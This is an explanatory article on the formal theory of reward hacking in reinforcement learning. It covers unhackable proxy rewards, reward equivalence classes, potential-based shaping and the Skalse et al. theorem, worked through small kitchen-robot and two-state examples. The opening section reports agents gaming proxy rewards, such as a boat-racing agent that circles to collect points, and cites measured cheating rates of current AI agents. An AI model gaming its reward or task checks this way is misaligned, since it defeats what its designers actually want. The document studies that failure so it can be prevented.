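# Reward equivalence classes and what makes a proxy reward trivially unhackable

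## What are a proxy reward, a policy ordering and an unhackable proxy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. A designer tries to choose the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, so that high totals correspond to good behaviour. This is hard for complicated tasks, and the chosen rule often only resembles what the designer had in mind. Researchers therefore distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent optimises. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to poor results under the true reward.

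In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI describe training an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They hoped it would finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

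The problem persists in current AI agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These are observations of particular agents, but we can also ask which proxies could never mislead an agent in this way, however hard it optimised them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), also circulated as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking to answer this question. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising expected return under the proxy can never lower expected return under the true reward. To use this definition, we need to know what an expected return is and which policies are being compared.

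### Policies, visit counts and value

An environment here consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It doesn't include a reward function, so the same environment can be paired with many different rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

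The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following π. This is the "expected return" in the definition above.

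There is a second way to compute J(π), and most of the theory rests on it. For each state s and action a, take the probability that the policy is in s and takes a at step t, multiply it by γ^t, and add up over all steps:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These are the policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call them the occupancy measure. Now write out the value as a sum over time, and inside it a sum over everything that could happen at each step. Since R(s, a) does not depend on the step, one can change the order of the two sums and pull it out:

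J(π) = Σₜ γ^t Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

A policy's value is the reward R(s, a) times the visit count for each state and action, summed over all states and actions. (If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average over the possible next states.) The environment and the policy determine the visit counts, and the rewards are only the weights on those counts, so value is linear in the visit counts.

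A small invented example will do for all the definitions. A robot lives in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. It starts in the hall, and at each step it can stay in its room or cross to the other one. The discount factor is 0.9. Consider three policies. "Rest" never leaves the hall. "Settle" crosses to the kitchen at once and stays there. "Shuttle" crosses at every step. Their visit counts are:

| Policy | Stay in hall | Cross to kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Cross to hall |
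|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

Each row adds up to 10, because the robot does exactly one thing at every step and the discounted steps add up to 10.

### Ranking the three policies

Suppose the designer wants the dishes washed, and the robot washes them whenever it is in the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins in the kitchen, whatever the robot does next, and 0 for every step that begins in the hall. Multiplying these rewards by the visit counts gives Settle a value of 9, Shuttle 4.74 and Rest 0. A reward's policy ordering is its ranking of policies by value, which here is Settle, then Shuttle, then Rest.

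The next table lists four possible proxies alongside the true reward. The first four numeric columns give the rewards, and the last three give the resulting values.

| Reward | Stay in hall | Cross to kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Cross to hall | Rest | Settle | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.74 |
| Door counter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.26 |
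| Advance payment | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 4.74 |
| Flat reward | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The door counter gives the robot 1 each time it enters the kitchen. This may seem a sensible proxy, since a robot that never enters the kitchen washes nothing. But Shuttle beats Settle under the door counter and loses to it under the true reward. Two rewards form a hackable pair on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in strictly opposite ways:

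J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Because the definition requires strict preferences, a pair is not hackable just because the proxy assigns two policies equal value while the true reward ranks one higher.

Two rewards are equivalent if they induce the same ordering of the policies in the set. The advance payment is equivalent to the true reward. When the robot enters the kitchen, it immediately receives 9, which is what staying there from then on would be worth under the true reward, and it loses 9 if it leaves. All three values match those under the true reward, although equivalence requires only that the order match. Doubling every entry of the true reward would also give an equivalent reward, because it would double every value without changing the order.

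A proxy cannot be judged by how close its numbers are to the true ones, as the table shows. If each reward is treated as a list of four numbers, the door counter is at a straight-line distance of about 1.7 from the true reward, yet it is hackable. The advance payment is about 13.5 away and is equivalent to the true reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the point in general. Multiplying a reward by a large enough positive constant moves it as far away as one likes but preserves the ordering of policies. A very small reward and its negative are almost the same list of numbers, but they order the policies in opposite ways.

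*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition from rewards to models of the environment. The paper describes the underlying idea of safety as ordinal, because it depends only on which policy is better, and global, because these comparisons must be right across the whole policy set.

### Trivial rewards need not look trivial

A trivial reward gives every policy in the set the same value. A reward of 0 everywhere is trivial, and so is a reward of 5 everywhere, which gives every policy in the example a value of 50. The entries of a trivial reward can also differ. The flat reward in the table has entries of 9, −1, −10 and 0, but every policy in this environment has value 0 under it, because the penalties for staying in or leaving the kitchen cancel, after discounting, what the robot gains by entering it. For Settle the sum is 9 · 1 − 1 · 9, and for Shuttle it is 9 · 5.26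 − 10 · 4.74, which is also 0 before rounding.

Adding a trivial reward to any other reward also produces an equivalent one. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value C, so adding it raises every policy's value by C and leaves the ordering unchanged, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes in a proof. The advance payment, for example, is the true reward plus the flat reward, entry by entry. The flat reward is an instance of potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policies are best.

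The door counter also gives the robot a hint by encouraging it to enter the kitchen, but it deducts nothing when the robot leaves. DeepMind (2020) explained the boat race in a similar way, arguing that the points for targets were a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so they changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

### What hackability depends on

The definition is symmetric, so swapping the two rewards does not change whether they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues regard this as the main reason to think their definition too strict. A pair is hackable if a reversal exists anywhere in the policy set, so one elaborate behaviour that does very well under the true reward and badly under the proxy is enough, even if no agent would come across it in training. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

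Unhackability is also not transitive. A trivial reward ranks no policy above any other, so it is unhackable with respect to both a non-trivial reward and that reward's negative. But the non-trivial reward and its negative disagree about every pair of policies that they do not tie, so they are hackable with respect to each other.

Even when no reward is trivial, a designer who alters a proxy in steps, checking each version only against the one before, can end up with a hackable proxy without ever seeing a reversal. For example, the stay counter gives 1 only when the robot stays in the kitchen. It ties Shuttle with Rest and reverses nothing in the true reward's ordering, so the two rewards are unhackable on the three policies. If the stay counter is changed to also deduct 1 whenever the robot leaves the kitchen, Shuttle falls to −4.74, below Rest. The changed reward is still unhackable with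 respect to the stay counter, which ties those two policies, but it is hackable with respect to the true reward, which ranks Shuttle above Rest.

Whether a proxy is unhackable or trivial depends on the set of policies. Suppose we add a fourth policy, "Dawdle", which crosses from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.05 at each step and then stays there. Its visit count for staying in the kitchen is about 3.10, so its value is about 3.10 under both the true reward and the stay counter. Shuttle has value 4.74 under the true reward and 0 under the stay counter. The two rewards therefore rank Dawdle and Shuttle in opposite orders, which makes the pair hackable even though it was unhackable on the original three policies. If Rest and Shuttle were the only policies, the stay counter would be trivial, because both have value 0 under it.

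Whether a proxy is unhackable depends just as much on the environment. Suppose the kitchen door locks behind the robot, so that an attempt to cross back leaves it where it is. The robot can then enter the kitchen only once. An entry at step t is worth γ^t under the door counter and 9γ^t under the true reward, which gives 1 at every later step. The true value of any policy is therefore nine times its value under the door counter, so the two rewards are equivalent over all policies, even though the reward table hasn't changed. So it makes little sense to call a proxy unhackable without naming the environment and the policies.

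### The theorem and its two exceptions

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment, two rewards can be unhackable over the set of all policies only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

Trivial rewards are of little use to a designer. A trivial proxy is unhackable only because it gives every policy the same value, so an agent that optimises it may settle on any policy, including the worst one under the true reward. If the true reward is trivial, the designer has no preference between policies. If the designer does prefer some policies to others, an unhackable proxy that can guide training must be equivalent to the true reward.

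The advance payment shows that equivalent rewards can have different entries, so the theorem leaves the designer with more than the true reward itself. But the obvious ways of simplifying a reward usually produce one outside the equivalence class. Two such simplifications, which Skalse and colleagues discuss, are leaving out terms and overlooking fine distinctions between outcomes. The stay counter is the true reward with one term missing, and Dawdle was enough to make it hackable.

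## Which changes to a reward keep the ordering of all policies?

An unhackable proxy that can guide training has to come from the equivalence class of the true reward, the set of rewards that order all policies as the true reward does. A designer can change a reward and stay inside this class by multiplying every entry by the same positive number, adding the same number to every entry, adding a potential-based shaping term, or moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action (successor redistribution). Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a given environment, only these changes and their combinations keep a reward in the class. The theorem holds for any two rewards, although the paper is about inferring a person's goals from behaviour.

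### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by a number c multiplies the value of every policy by c, because value is a weighted sum of the rewards. If c is positive, the ordering stays the same. If c is 0, every policy has value 0 and the reward is trivial. If c is negative, the ordering reverses.

Adding a constant k to every reward gives the agent an extra k at each step, whatever it does. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to k/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ordering doesn't change.

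The argument that constant shifts keep the ordering of policies assumes that the agent receives the constant forever, but many tasks end. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 at each step until it finds the exit and 0 afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that leaves after three steps has value −2.71, and a policy that wanders forever has value −10. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step inside the maze, leaving after three steps is worth 2.71 and wandering forever is worth 10, so the robot does better by avoiding the exit. The theory treats the end of a task as a state that the agent never leaves, so a true constant shift would also add 2 at every step there.

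### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to speed up learning. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For each transition from a state s to a state s′, the designer then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The flat reward in the kitchen example has this form, with a potential of 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Entering the kitchen adds 0.9 · 10 − 0 = 9, staying there adds 9 − 10 = −1, and leaving adds 0 − 10 = −10.

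To see what shaping does to the value of a policy, follow one run of the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first n steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and only the two ends of the sum survive. There are finitely many states, so Φ can't grow without limit, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. The whole run therefore gains −Φ(s₀). Averaging over the possible starting states gives

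J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so E[Φ(s₀)] is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and preserves the whole ordering, even among bad policies. The sum also telescopes on each individual run, so the result covers policies that depend on history as well as those that depend only on the current state.

The visit counts also show this. Staying in a state counts here as leaving it and entering it again. An agent that enters a state at one step leaves it at the next, when rewards count for γ times as much. The discounted number of departures from a state is therefore γ times the discounted number of arrivals, plus the probability of starting there. For Shuttle, the discounted counts for the kitchen are 5.26 arrivals and 4.74 departures, which is 0.9 · 5.26. Shaping adds γΦ(s) for each arrival and subtracts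 Φ(s) for each departure, so the two cancel except for a term from the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

A constant shift is a special case of shaping. If the potential Φ is −k/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is k for every transition. So only three of the four changes in the list are independent.

For tasks that end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward. Otherwise, the amount that shaping adds to the return depends on the policy, which can change the ordering. For example, with a potential of 10 at the exit of the maze, 0 elsewhere and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.9³ · 10 = 7.29 to the return of a robot that gets out after three steps and nothing to the return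 of a robot that never gets out.

### What goes wrong without a potential

Suppose we keep the true reward in the kitchen example and add a bonus of 2 each time the robot enters the kitchen. Settle rises from 9 to 11, but Shuttle rises from 4.74 to 15.26 and overtakes it. A potential of 2.22 in the kitchen gives the same bonus on entry, but it also deducts 0.22 for each step the robot stays and 2.22 when it leaves. These deductions return Settle to 9 and Shuttle to 4.74.

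The best-known case of this mistake comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent learned to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal. As researchers usually retell the story, an early reward was positive for moving towards the goal and zero for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in circles. To use invented numbers, suppose a lap takes the bicycle from 100 metres away to 90 metres and back to 100, and each metre of progress earns 1. The agent earns 10 per lap and can ride laps indefinitely. If the designer instead uses minus the distance to the goal as a potential, the second half of the lap cancels the reward from the first half, apart from a small difference due to discounting, and riding laps gives no advantage over any other way of spending the time.

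Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also gave methods for building potentials from hints that designers like to use, such as the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals reached. So the designer of the bicycle task can still reward progress, but has to penalize lost progress too.

Ng and colleagues proved that no other kind of bonus is as safe if the designer knows nothing else about the task. For any bonus that doesn't come from a potential, there is some environment and some original reward for which adding the bonus makes a worse policy look best.

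Suppose a designer fixes a bonus F before knowing the environment or the original reward. If F gives two actions different bonuses for the same transition from state s to state s′, adding it can reverse the agent's choice between them. This happens when both actions lead from s to s′ and the original reward favours the action with the lower bonus by half the difference between the bonuses. So F can depend only on s and s′.

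Now pick any state z, and let −Φ(s) stand for the total discounted bonus from going straight from s to z and staying there. The agent could also go to s′ first and then on to z, which earns a total bonus of F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′). If the two totals agree for every s and s′, then

F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s), and so F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In that case F is a shaping term and Φ is its potential. If the totals differ for some pair of routes, we can construct an environment in which the agent has to choose between them, and an original reward that slightly favours the route with the lower bonus. Adding F then makes the agent choose the wrong route.

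In this proof, a critic chooses both the environment and the original reward after seeing the bonus. A designer who knows either of them has more options. For example, doubling a reward is the same as adding a bonus equal to the reward. This bonus usually can't be derived from a potential function, but it keeps the ordering of policies because the designer matched it to the original reward. A designer who knows the environment can also use successor redistribution.

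### Successor redistribution

A reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action. Suppose the kitchen door in our example sticks, so that an attempt to cross from the hall succeeds only 80 percent of the time. A designer could add 1 to the reward whenever the robot gets through and −4 whenever the door sticks. The average change per attempt is 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 4 = 0, so every policy keeps the same value, even though the table of rewards now seems to encourage the robot to enter the kitchen.

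Successor redistribution is any change to R(s, a, s′) that keeps the average reward over next states the same for each state and action. A policy's value is the sum of these averages times its visit counts, and redistribution changes neither. Every policy therefore keeps exactly the same value, whereas shaping can shift all the values by the same amount.

Redistribution also permits any change to the reward for an impossible transition, because that transition has a weight of 0 in the average. If a robot can't pass through walls, a reward of a million for doing so doesn't affect the ordering. When each action has only one possible outcome, redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions.

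"Can't happen" and "80 percent of the time" are facts about one environment, and if the door gets unstuck, the reward above is no longer harmless. This is why Ng and colleagues couldn't have included redistribution in a rule meant for unknown environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several earlier studies of which rewards fit the same behaviour only considered rewards that depend on the state, or on the state and the action. Such rewards leave nothing to redistribute, so this part of the equivalence class didn't show up in those studies.

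Shaping and redistribution together allow changes that neither allows alone. Suppose the designer's software accepts only rewards that depend on the state and action. A shaping term usually depends on the next state too, so the designer can't enter it directly, but can enter its average, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which is a redistribution of the original term. With the sticking door and a potential of 10 in the kitchen, the robot would get 7.2 for each attempt to cross, instead of 9 for each success and 0 for each failure.

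### Why there are no other changes

Skalse and Abate assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. If some states were unreachable, one could change their rewards freely without affecting the ordering of policies. Under these assumptions, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if one can turn the first into the second by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and successor redistribution, in any order.

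The "if" direction is already established. Scaling multiplies every policy's value J by the same positive number, shaping adds the same number to every policy's value, and redistribution leaves the values unchanged. Any combination of these changes turns J into aJ + b with a > 0, which preserves the ordering of policies.

To prove the "only if" half, we start from two rewards R₁ and R₂ that order all policies alike and find the changes that connect them. We first show that their values satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some positive a. This needs proof because many functions, such as cubing, preserve order without being straight lines.

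What rules out such functions is that value is linear in the visit counts, and that the policies are numerous enough. Skalse and Abate look at the policies that take every action with some positive probability, and show that their visit counts fill a solid region, so that from any point in it one can move a little in every direction that the balance of arrivals and departures allows and still find a policy. Inside this region, the policies that tie under a reward form parallel flat slices, like the contour lines of an evenly sloping hillside. If two rewards have the same ordering, they have the same ties and so the same slices. Two even slopes with the same contour lines can differ only in steepness and in overall height, which are a and b. They also rise in the same direction, so a is positive. (If both rewards are trivial there is no slope, and a = 1 will do.)

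Next, we multiply R₂ by a and add b(1 − γ) to every entry. The resulting reward, R₃, gives every policy the same value as R₁ does. We still need to determine whether two rewards that give every policy the same value can differ in some way we haven't considered.

In the original kitchen example, where the door works, we can check this by hand. A reward is a list of four numbers, for staying in the hall, crossing to the kitchen, staying in the kitchen and crossing to the hall. Suppose a change to this list does not alter the values of Rest, Settle and Shuttle. Rest always stays in the hall, so the change for staying there must be 0. Settle crosses once and stays in the kitchen for 9 discounted steps, so the change for crossing to the kitchen must be −9 times the change for staying there. Shuttle then determines the change for crossing back. The only such changes are multiples of the flat reward,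 (0, 9, −1, −10). So every reward that gives these policies the same values as the true reward does is the true reward plus a multiple of the flat reward, which is a shaping term.

The general proof uses the same counting argument. Averaging a reward over next states removes the effect of redistribution and leaves |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the value of every policy imposes |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 independent equations on these numbers, which leaves |S| − 1 of them free. Shaping also has |S| − 1 free numbers, because there is one potential per state and E[Φ(s₀)] must be 0 for the values to stay exactly the same. Shaping therefore accounts for all the remaining freedom, so R₁ and R₃ can differ only by shaping and redistribution. In the kitchen example, there are four numbers, three equations and one free number.

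This count also gives a sense of how large an equivalence class is. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward has 400 entries after averaging. If all policies' values may shift by the same amount, shaping can change the reward in 100 independent directions without affecting the ordering. The other 300 directions do affect it, except for the one that only rescales the reward. A designer can therefore change a reward in many ways and stay within its class, but most arbitrary edits will move it outside.

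The theorem also settles what a trivial reward can look like. A trivial reward ties every pair of policies, and so does the reward that is 0 everywhere. They are therefore equivalent, and one can get from the zero reward to any trivial reward by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Scaling zero gives zero, so only shaping and redistribution do anything. The trivial rewards are exactly those whose average for each state and action has the form

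R(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. There is then a simple test for equivalence. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if and only if R₂ − cR₁ is trivial for some positive number c.

The theorem concerns changes that preserve the ordering of all policies. A larger family of changes keeps the same policies optimal but can reorder the rest.

### The two-state world

Skalse and colleagues, in their paper on reward hacking, use an environment small enough to draw all its equivalence classes. It has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and each action always leads to the state with the same number. The agent starts in each state with probability one half, and the discount factor is 0.5. We write r₀₁ for the reward for taking action 1 in state 0, and define r₀₀, r₁₀ and r₁₁ similarly.

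There are four deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Write π₁₀ for the policy that takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1, so that it changes state at every step. If it starts in state 0, it leaves that state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives a visit count of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 for that move and 2/3 for the move back. If it starts in state 1, the numbers swap. The average is 1 for each move, so the policy has value r₀₁ + r₁₀. The other three policies work out in the same way:

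| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5r₀₀ + 0.5r₁₀ |
| π₀₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | r₀₀ + r₁₁ |
| π₁₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | r₀₁ + r₁₀ |
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5r₀₁ + 1.5r₁₁ |

It is hard to see from these formulas which rewards are equivalent. But we may shape a reward however we like without changing its ordering, so we can use shaping to get rid of two of the four numbers. Staying in state 0 adds 0.5Φ(0) − Φ(0) = −0.5Φ(0) to the reward. If we set Φ(0) = 2r₀₀, the reward for staying in state 0 becomes 0, and Φ(1) = 2r₁₁ does the same for state 1. The rewards for moving become

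x = r₀₁ + r₁₁ − 2r₀₀ for the move from 0 to 1

y = r₁₀ + r₀₀ − 2r₁₁ for the move from 1 to 0

Every reward in this world is therefore equivalent to one that gives x for moving from 0 to 1, y for moving back, and nothing for staying. Under the shaped reward, π₀₀ has value y/2, π₀₁ has value 0, π₁₀ has value x + y, and π₁₁ has value x/2. Each policy's original value is its shaped value plus r₀₀ + r₁₁, the average of the two potentials.

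We can plot each reward as a point (x, y) in the plane. Shaping doesn't move the point, because the changes to the four entries cancel in the formulas for x and y. Redistribution doesn't move it either, because every action has a single outcome. Scaling by c moves the point to (cx, cy). The theorem of Skalse and Abate then implies that two rewards are equivalent exactly when their points lie on the same ray from the origin, and that the trivial rewards are exactly those at the origin. A single angle therefore identifies each nontrivial class in this world.

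The reward with r₀₀ = 0, r₀₁ = 1, r₁₀ = −2 and r₁₁ = −1 is trivial, because x = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 and y = −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The table shows that all four policies have value −1, even though staying in state 0 gives a higher reward than staying in state 1, and moving from 1 to 0 gives the lowest reward. This reward is the zero reward shaped with a potential of 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1.

Skalse and colleagues give another reward for this world, with r₀₀ = 0, r₀₁ = 3, r₁₀ = 2 and r₁₁ = 1. Here x is 4 and y is 0. This reward orders all policies exactly as a reward of 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 0 otherwise would. The policies π₀₀ and π₀₁ never make that move, so they tie for last. π₁₁ makes it at most once, and π₁₀ makes it repeatedly and ranks first.

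Two rewards can order the four deterministic policies the same way and still disagree about policies that choose at random. The rewards at (4, 1) and (4, 2) both rank π₁₀ first, then π₁₁, then π₀₀, then π₀₁, but they lie on different rays, so they can't order all policies the same way. For example, a policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 1 with probability 0.3 at each step has value 1.82 under the first reward and 2.14 under the second, while π₁₁ has value 2 under both.

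### The kitchen rewards again

The flat with the hall and the kitchen has the same layout as the two-state world, so the same method works for the proxies in the first section. The discount factor is now 0.9, and the potentials that remove the rewards for staying are 10 times those rewards. This gives

x = (cross to kitchen) + 9 · (stay in kitchen) − 10 · (stay in hall)

y = (cross to hall) + 9 · (stay in hall) − 10 · (stay in kitchen)

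| Reward | x | y | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | −9 | |
| True reward, doubled | 18 | −18 | Equivalent |
| Advance payment | 9 | −9 | Equivalent |
| Flat reward | 0 | 0 | Trivial |
| Door counter | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| Stay counter | 9 | −10 | Neither |

The true reward and the advance payment are the same point, although their entries differ. After shaping, both give the robot 9 for entering the kitchen and −9 for leaving it. The door counter lacks the penalty for leaving, and its direction is 45 degrees away from the true reward's. The stay counter gives the robot 9 for entering and −10 for leaving, so its direction is only about 3 degrees off. It still isn't equivalent to the true reward, as the comparison of Dawdle and Shuttle showed.

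## Why are only equivalent or trivial proxies unhackable over all policies?

The stay counter points only about 3 degrees away from the true reward, and it is still hackable. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, so is every other proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, however small the difference. They proved it for finite environments in which the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state, and the full statement also covers smaller sets of policies:

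If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are also equivalent on it.

A set of policies is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set, because even a probability of 0.001 can go slightly down as well as up. The theorem applies to the set of all policies because it contains this open set, but not to a finite set of policies, which contains no open set.

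Over all policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. Skalse and colleagues leave out equivalence in their abstract, where they write that "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", and Karwowski and colleagues leave it out when they summarise the theorem. The shortened version is wrong, because a reward and its double are unhackable and neither has to be constant. A reader of the abstract could conclude that no useful proxy is ever unhackable, when every shaped or rescaled version of the true reward is. The word "constant" also has to refer to the values of policies, since the entries of a trivial reward can differ.

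### How a tie becomes a reversal

In the two-state world of the previous section, two numbers describe any reward up to equivalence: x for moving from state 0 to state 1 and y for moving back. Let the true reward be (4, 1) and the proxy (4, 0), which leaves out the smaller term. The four deterministic policies π₁₀, π₁₁, π₀₀ and π₀₁ have true values 5, 2, 0.5 and 0, and proxy values 4, 2, 0 and 0. The proxy ties the last two policies, which the true reward separates, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two deterministic policies.

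π₀₁ never moves, but we can change it so that it leaves state 0 with probability 0.1 at each step and still always stays in state 1. If the agent starts in state 0, the expected discounted number of departures is 0.1/(1 − 0.5 · 0.9) = 0.182. It starts there half the time, so the visit count for this move is 0.091. The agent never moves back, so the changed policy has the same value under both rewards, 4 · 0.091 = 0.364.

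| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| π₀₀: always stay in 0, always leave 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always stay in 1, leave 0 with probability 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. The same argument works whenever a non-trivial proxy ties two policies that the true reward separates. We slightly change the policy with the lower true value, in a direction that raises its proxy value. It then has the higher proxy value and, if the change is small enough, still has the lower true value. (If both policies already have the highest possible proxy value, we instead slightly change the other policy to lower its proxy value.) Swapping the two rewards gives the same result for policies that the true reward ties and the proxy separates. An unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must therefore have exactly the same ties.

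This works only if there is always a policy in between that is slightly better than the one we started with, so the proofs have to show that such a policy always exists.

### Mixing the best policy with the worst

Skalse and colleagues give a short proof for policies that may depend on the agent's whole history. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both. Otherwise, we could take a best policy for each reward, and each reward would rank its own best policy strictly above the other's, which is a reversal. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. We write π\* for the shared best policy and π⊥ for the shared worst.

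Now let the agent toss a weighted coin once, before it starts. With probability λ it follows π\* for the whole run, and otherwise it follows π⊥. Call this mixed policy π_λ. Under either reward its value is

J(π_λ) = λJ(π\*) + (1 − λ)J(π⊥)

Since neither reward is trivial, this value rises steadily from the lowest possible to the highest possible as λ goes from 0 to 1. Therefore, for any policy π, there is exactly one λ = α at which π_α has the same value as π under R₁, and exactly one λ = β at which π_β has the same value as π under R₂.

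If the marks differ, say α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, then the mixed policy at 0.5 has a higher value than π under R₁ and a lower value under R₂, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the two marks must therefore be equal for every policy. A policy with a higher mark has a higher value under both rewards, so the rewards order all policies the same way.

The coin toss is a problem if we only allow policies that use only the current state, because such a policy can't depend on how the coin landed earlier. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies differs from choosing one of them at the start. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, an agent that picks left or right once and sticks with it behaves differently from one that picks again at every step. In the kitchen example, a fair coin toss between Rest and Settle is worth the average of 0 and 9, which is 4.5. A robot with the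 averaged action probabilities tries to enter the kitchen with probability 0.5 at every step, soon succeeds, and gets a value of 8.18.

Skalse and colleagues switch to a different proof here, but for the set of all policies we can repair the short one. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the visit counts of all policies form a convex set, so if we average the visit counts of two policies, some policy has that average as its own visit counts. For Rest and Settle, that policy crosses from the hall with probability 1/11 at each step and then stays in the kitchen. It stays in the hall 5 times, crosses 0.5 times and stays in the kitchen 4.5 times, which is halfway between the two. A policy's value depends only on its visit counts, so we can replace every coin toss with such a policy and keep the rest of the argument.

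What the longer proof adds is that it also covers much smaller sets of policies, which may not contain these mixtures.

### The proof for smaller sets

The longer proof works in the space of visit counts. It relies on a fact we have already used without proof, that we can move a policy's visit counts slightly in any possible direction by slightly changing its action probabilities. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues first count dimensions.

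A policy has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state, because the last one follows from the others. That makes |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. The visit counts are |S||A| numbers, which seems too many, but equations tie them together. This is where potential-based shaping enters the proof. We saw that there are |S| − 1 independent ways to shape a reward without changing any policy's value. Each of them amounts to a linear equation that every policy's visit counts satisfy. One more equation comes from the fact that the visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). So the visit counts can vary in at most

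|S||A| − (|S| − 1) − 1 = |S|(|A| − 1)

dimensions, the same number as the policies themselves.

Two different policies that take every action with positive probability have different visit counts, because dividing each count by the total for its state gives back the action probabilities. If a continuous map between spaces of the same dimension never sends two points to the same place, it turns open sets into open sets, a result in topology called invariance of domain. An open set of these policies therefore has an open set of visit counts. This means that the visit counts of any policy in the set lie at the center of a small ball, and every point in the ball gives the visit counts of some policy in the set.

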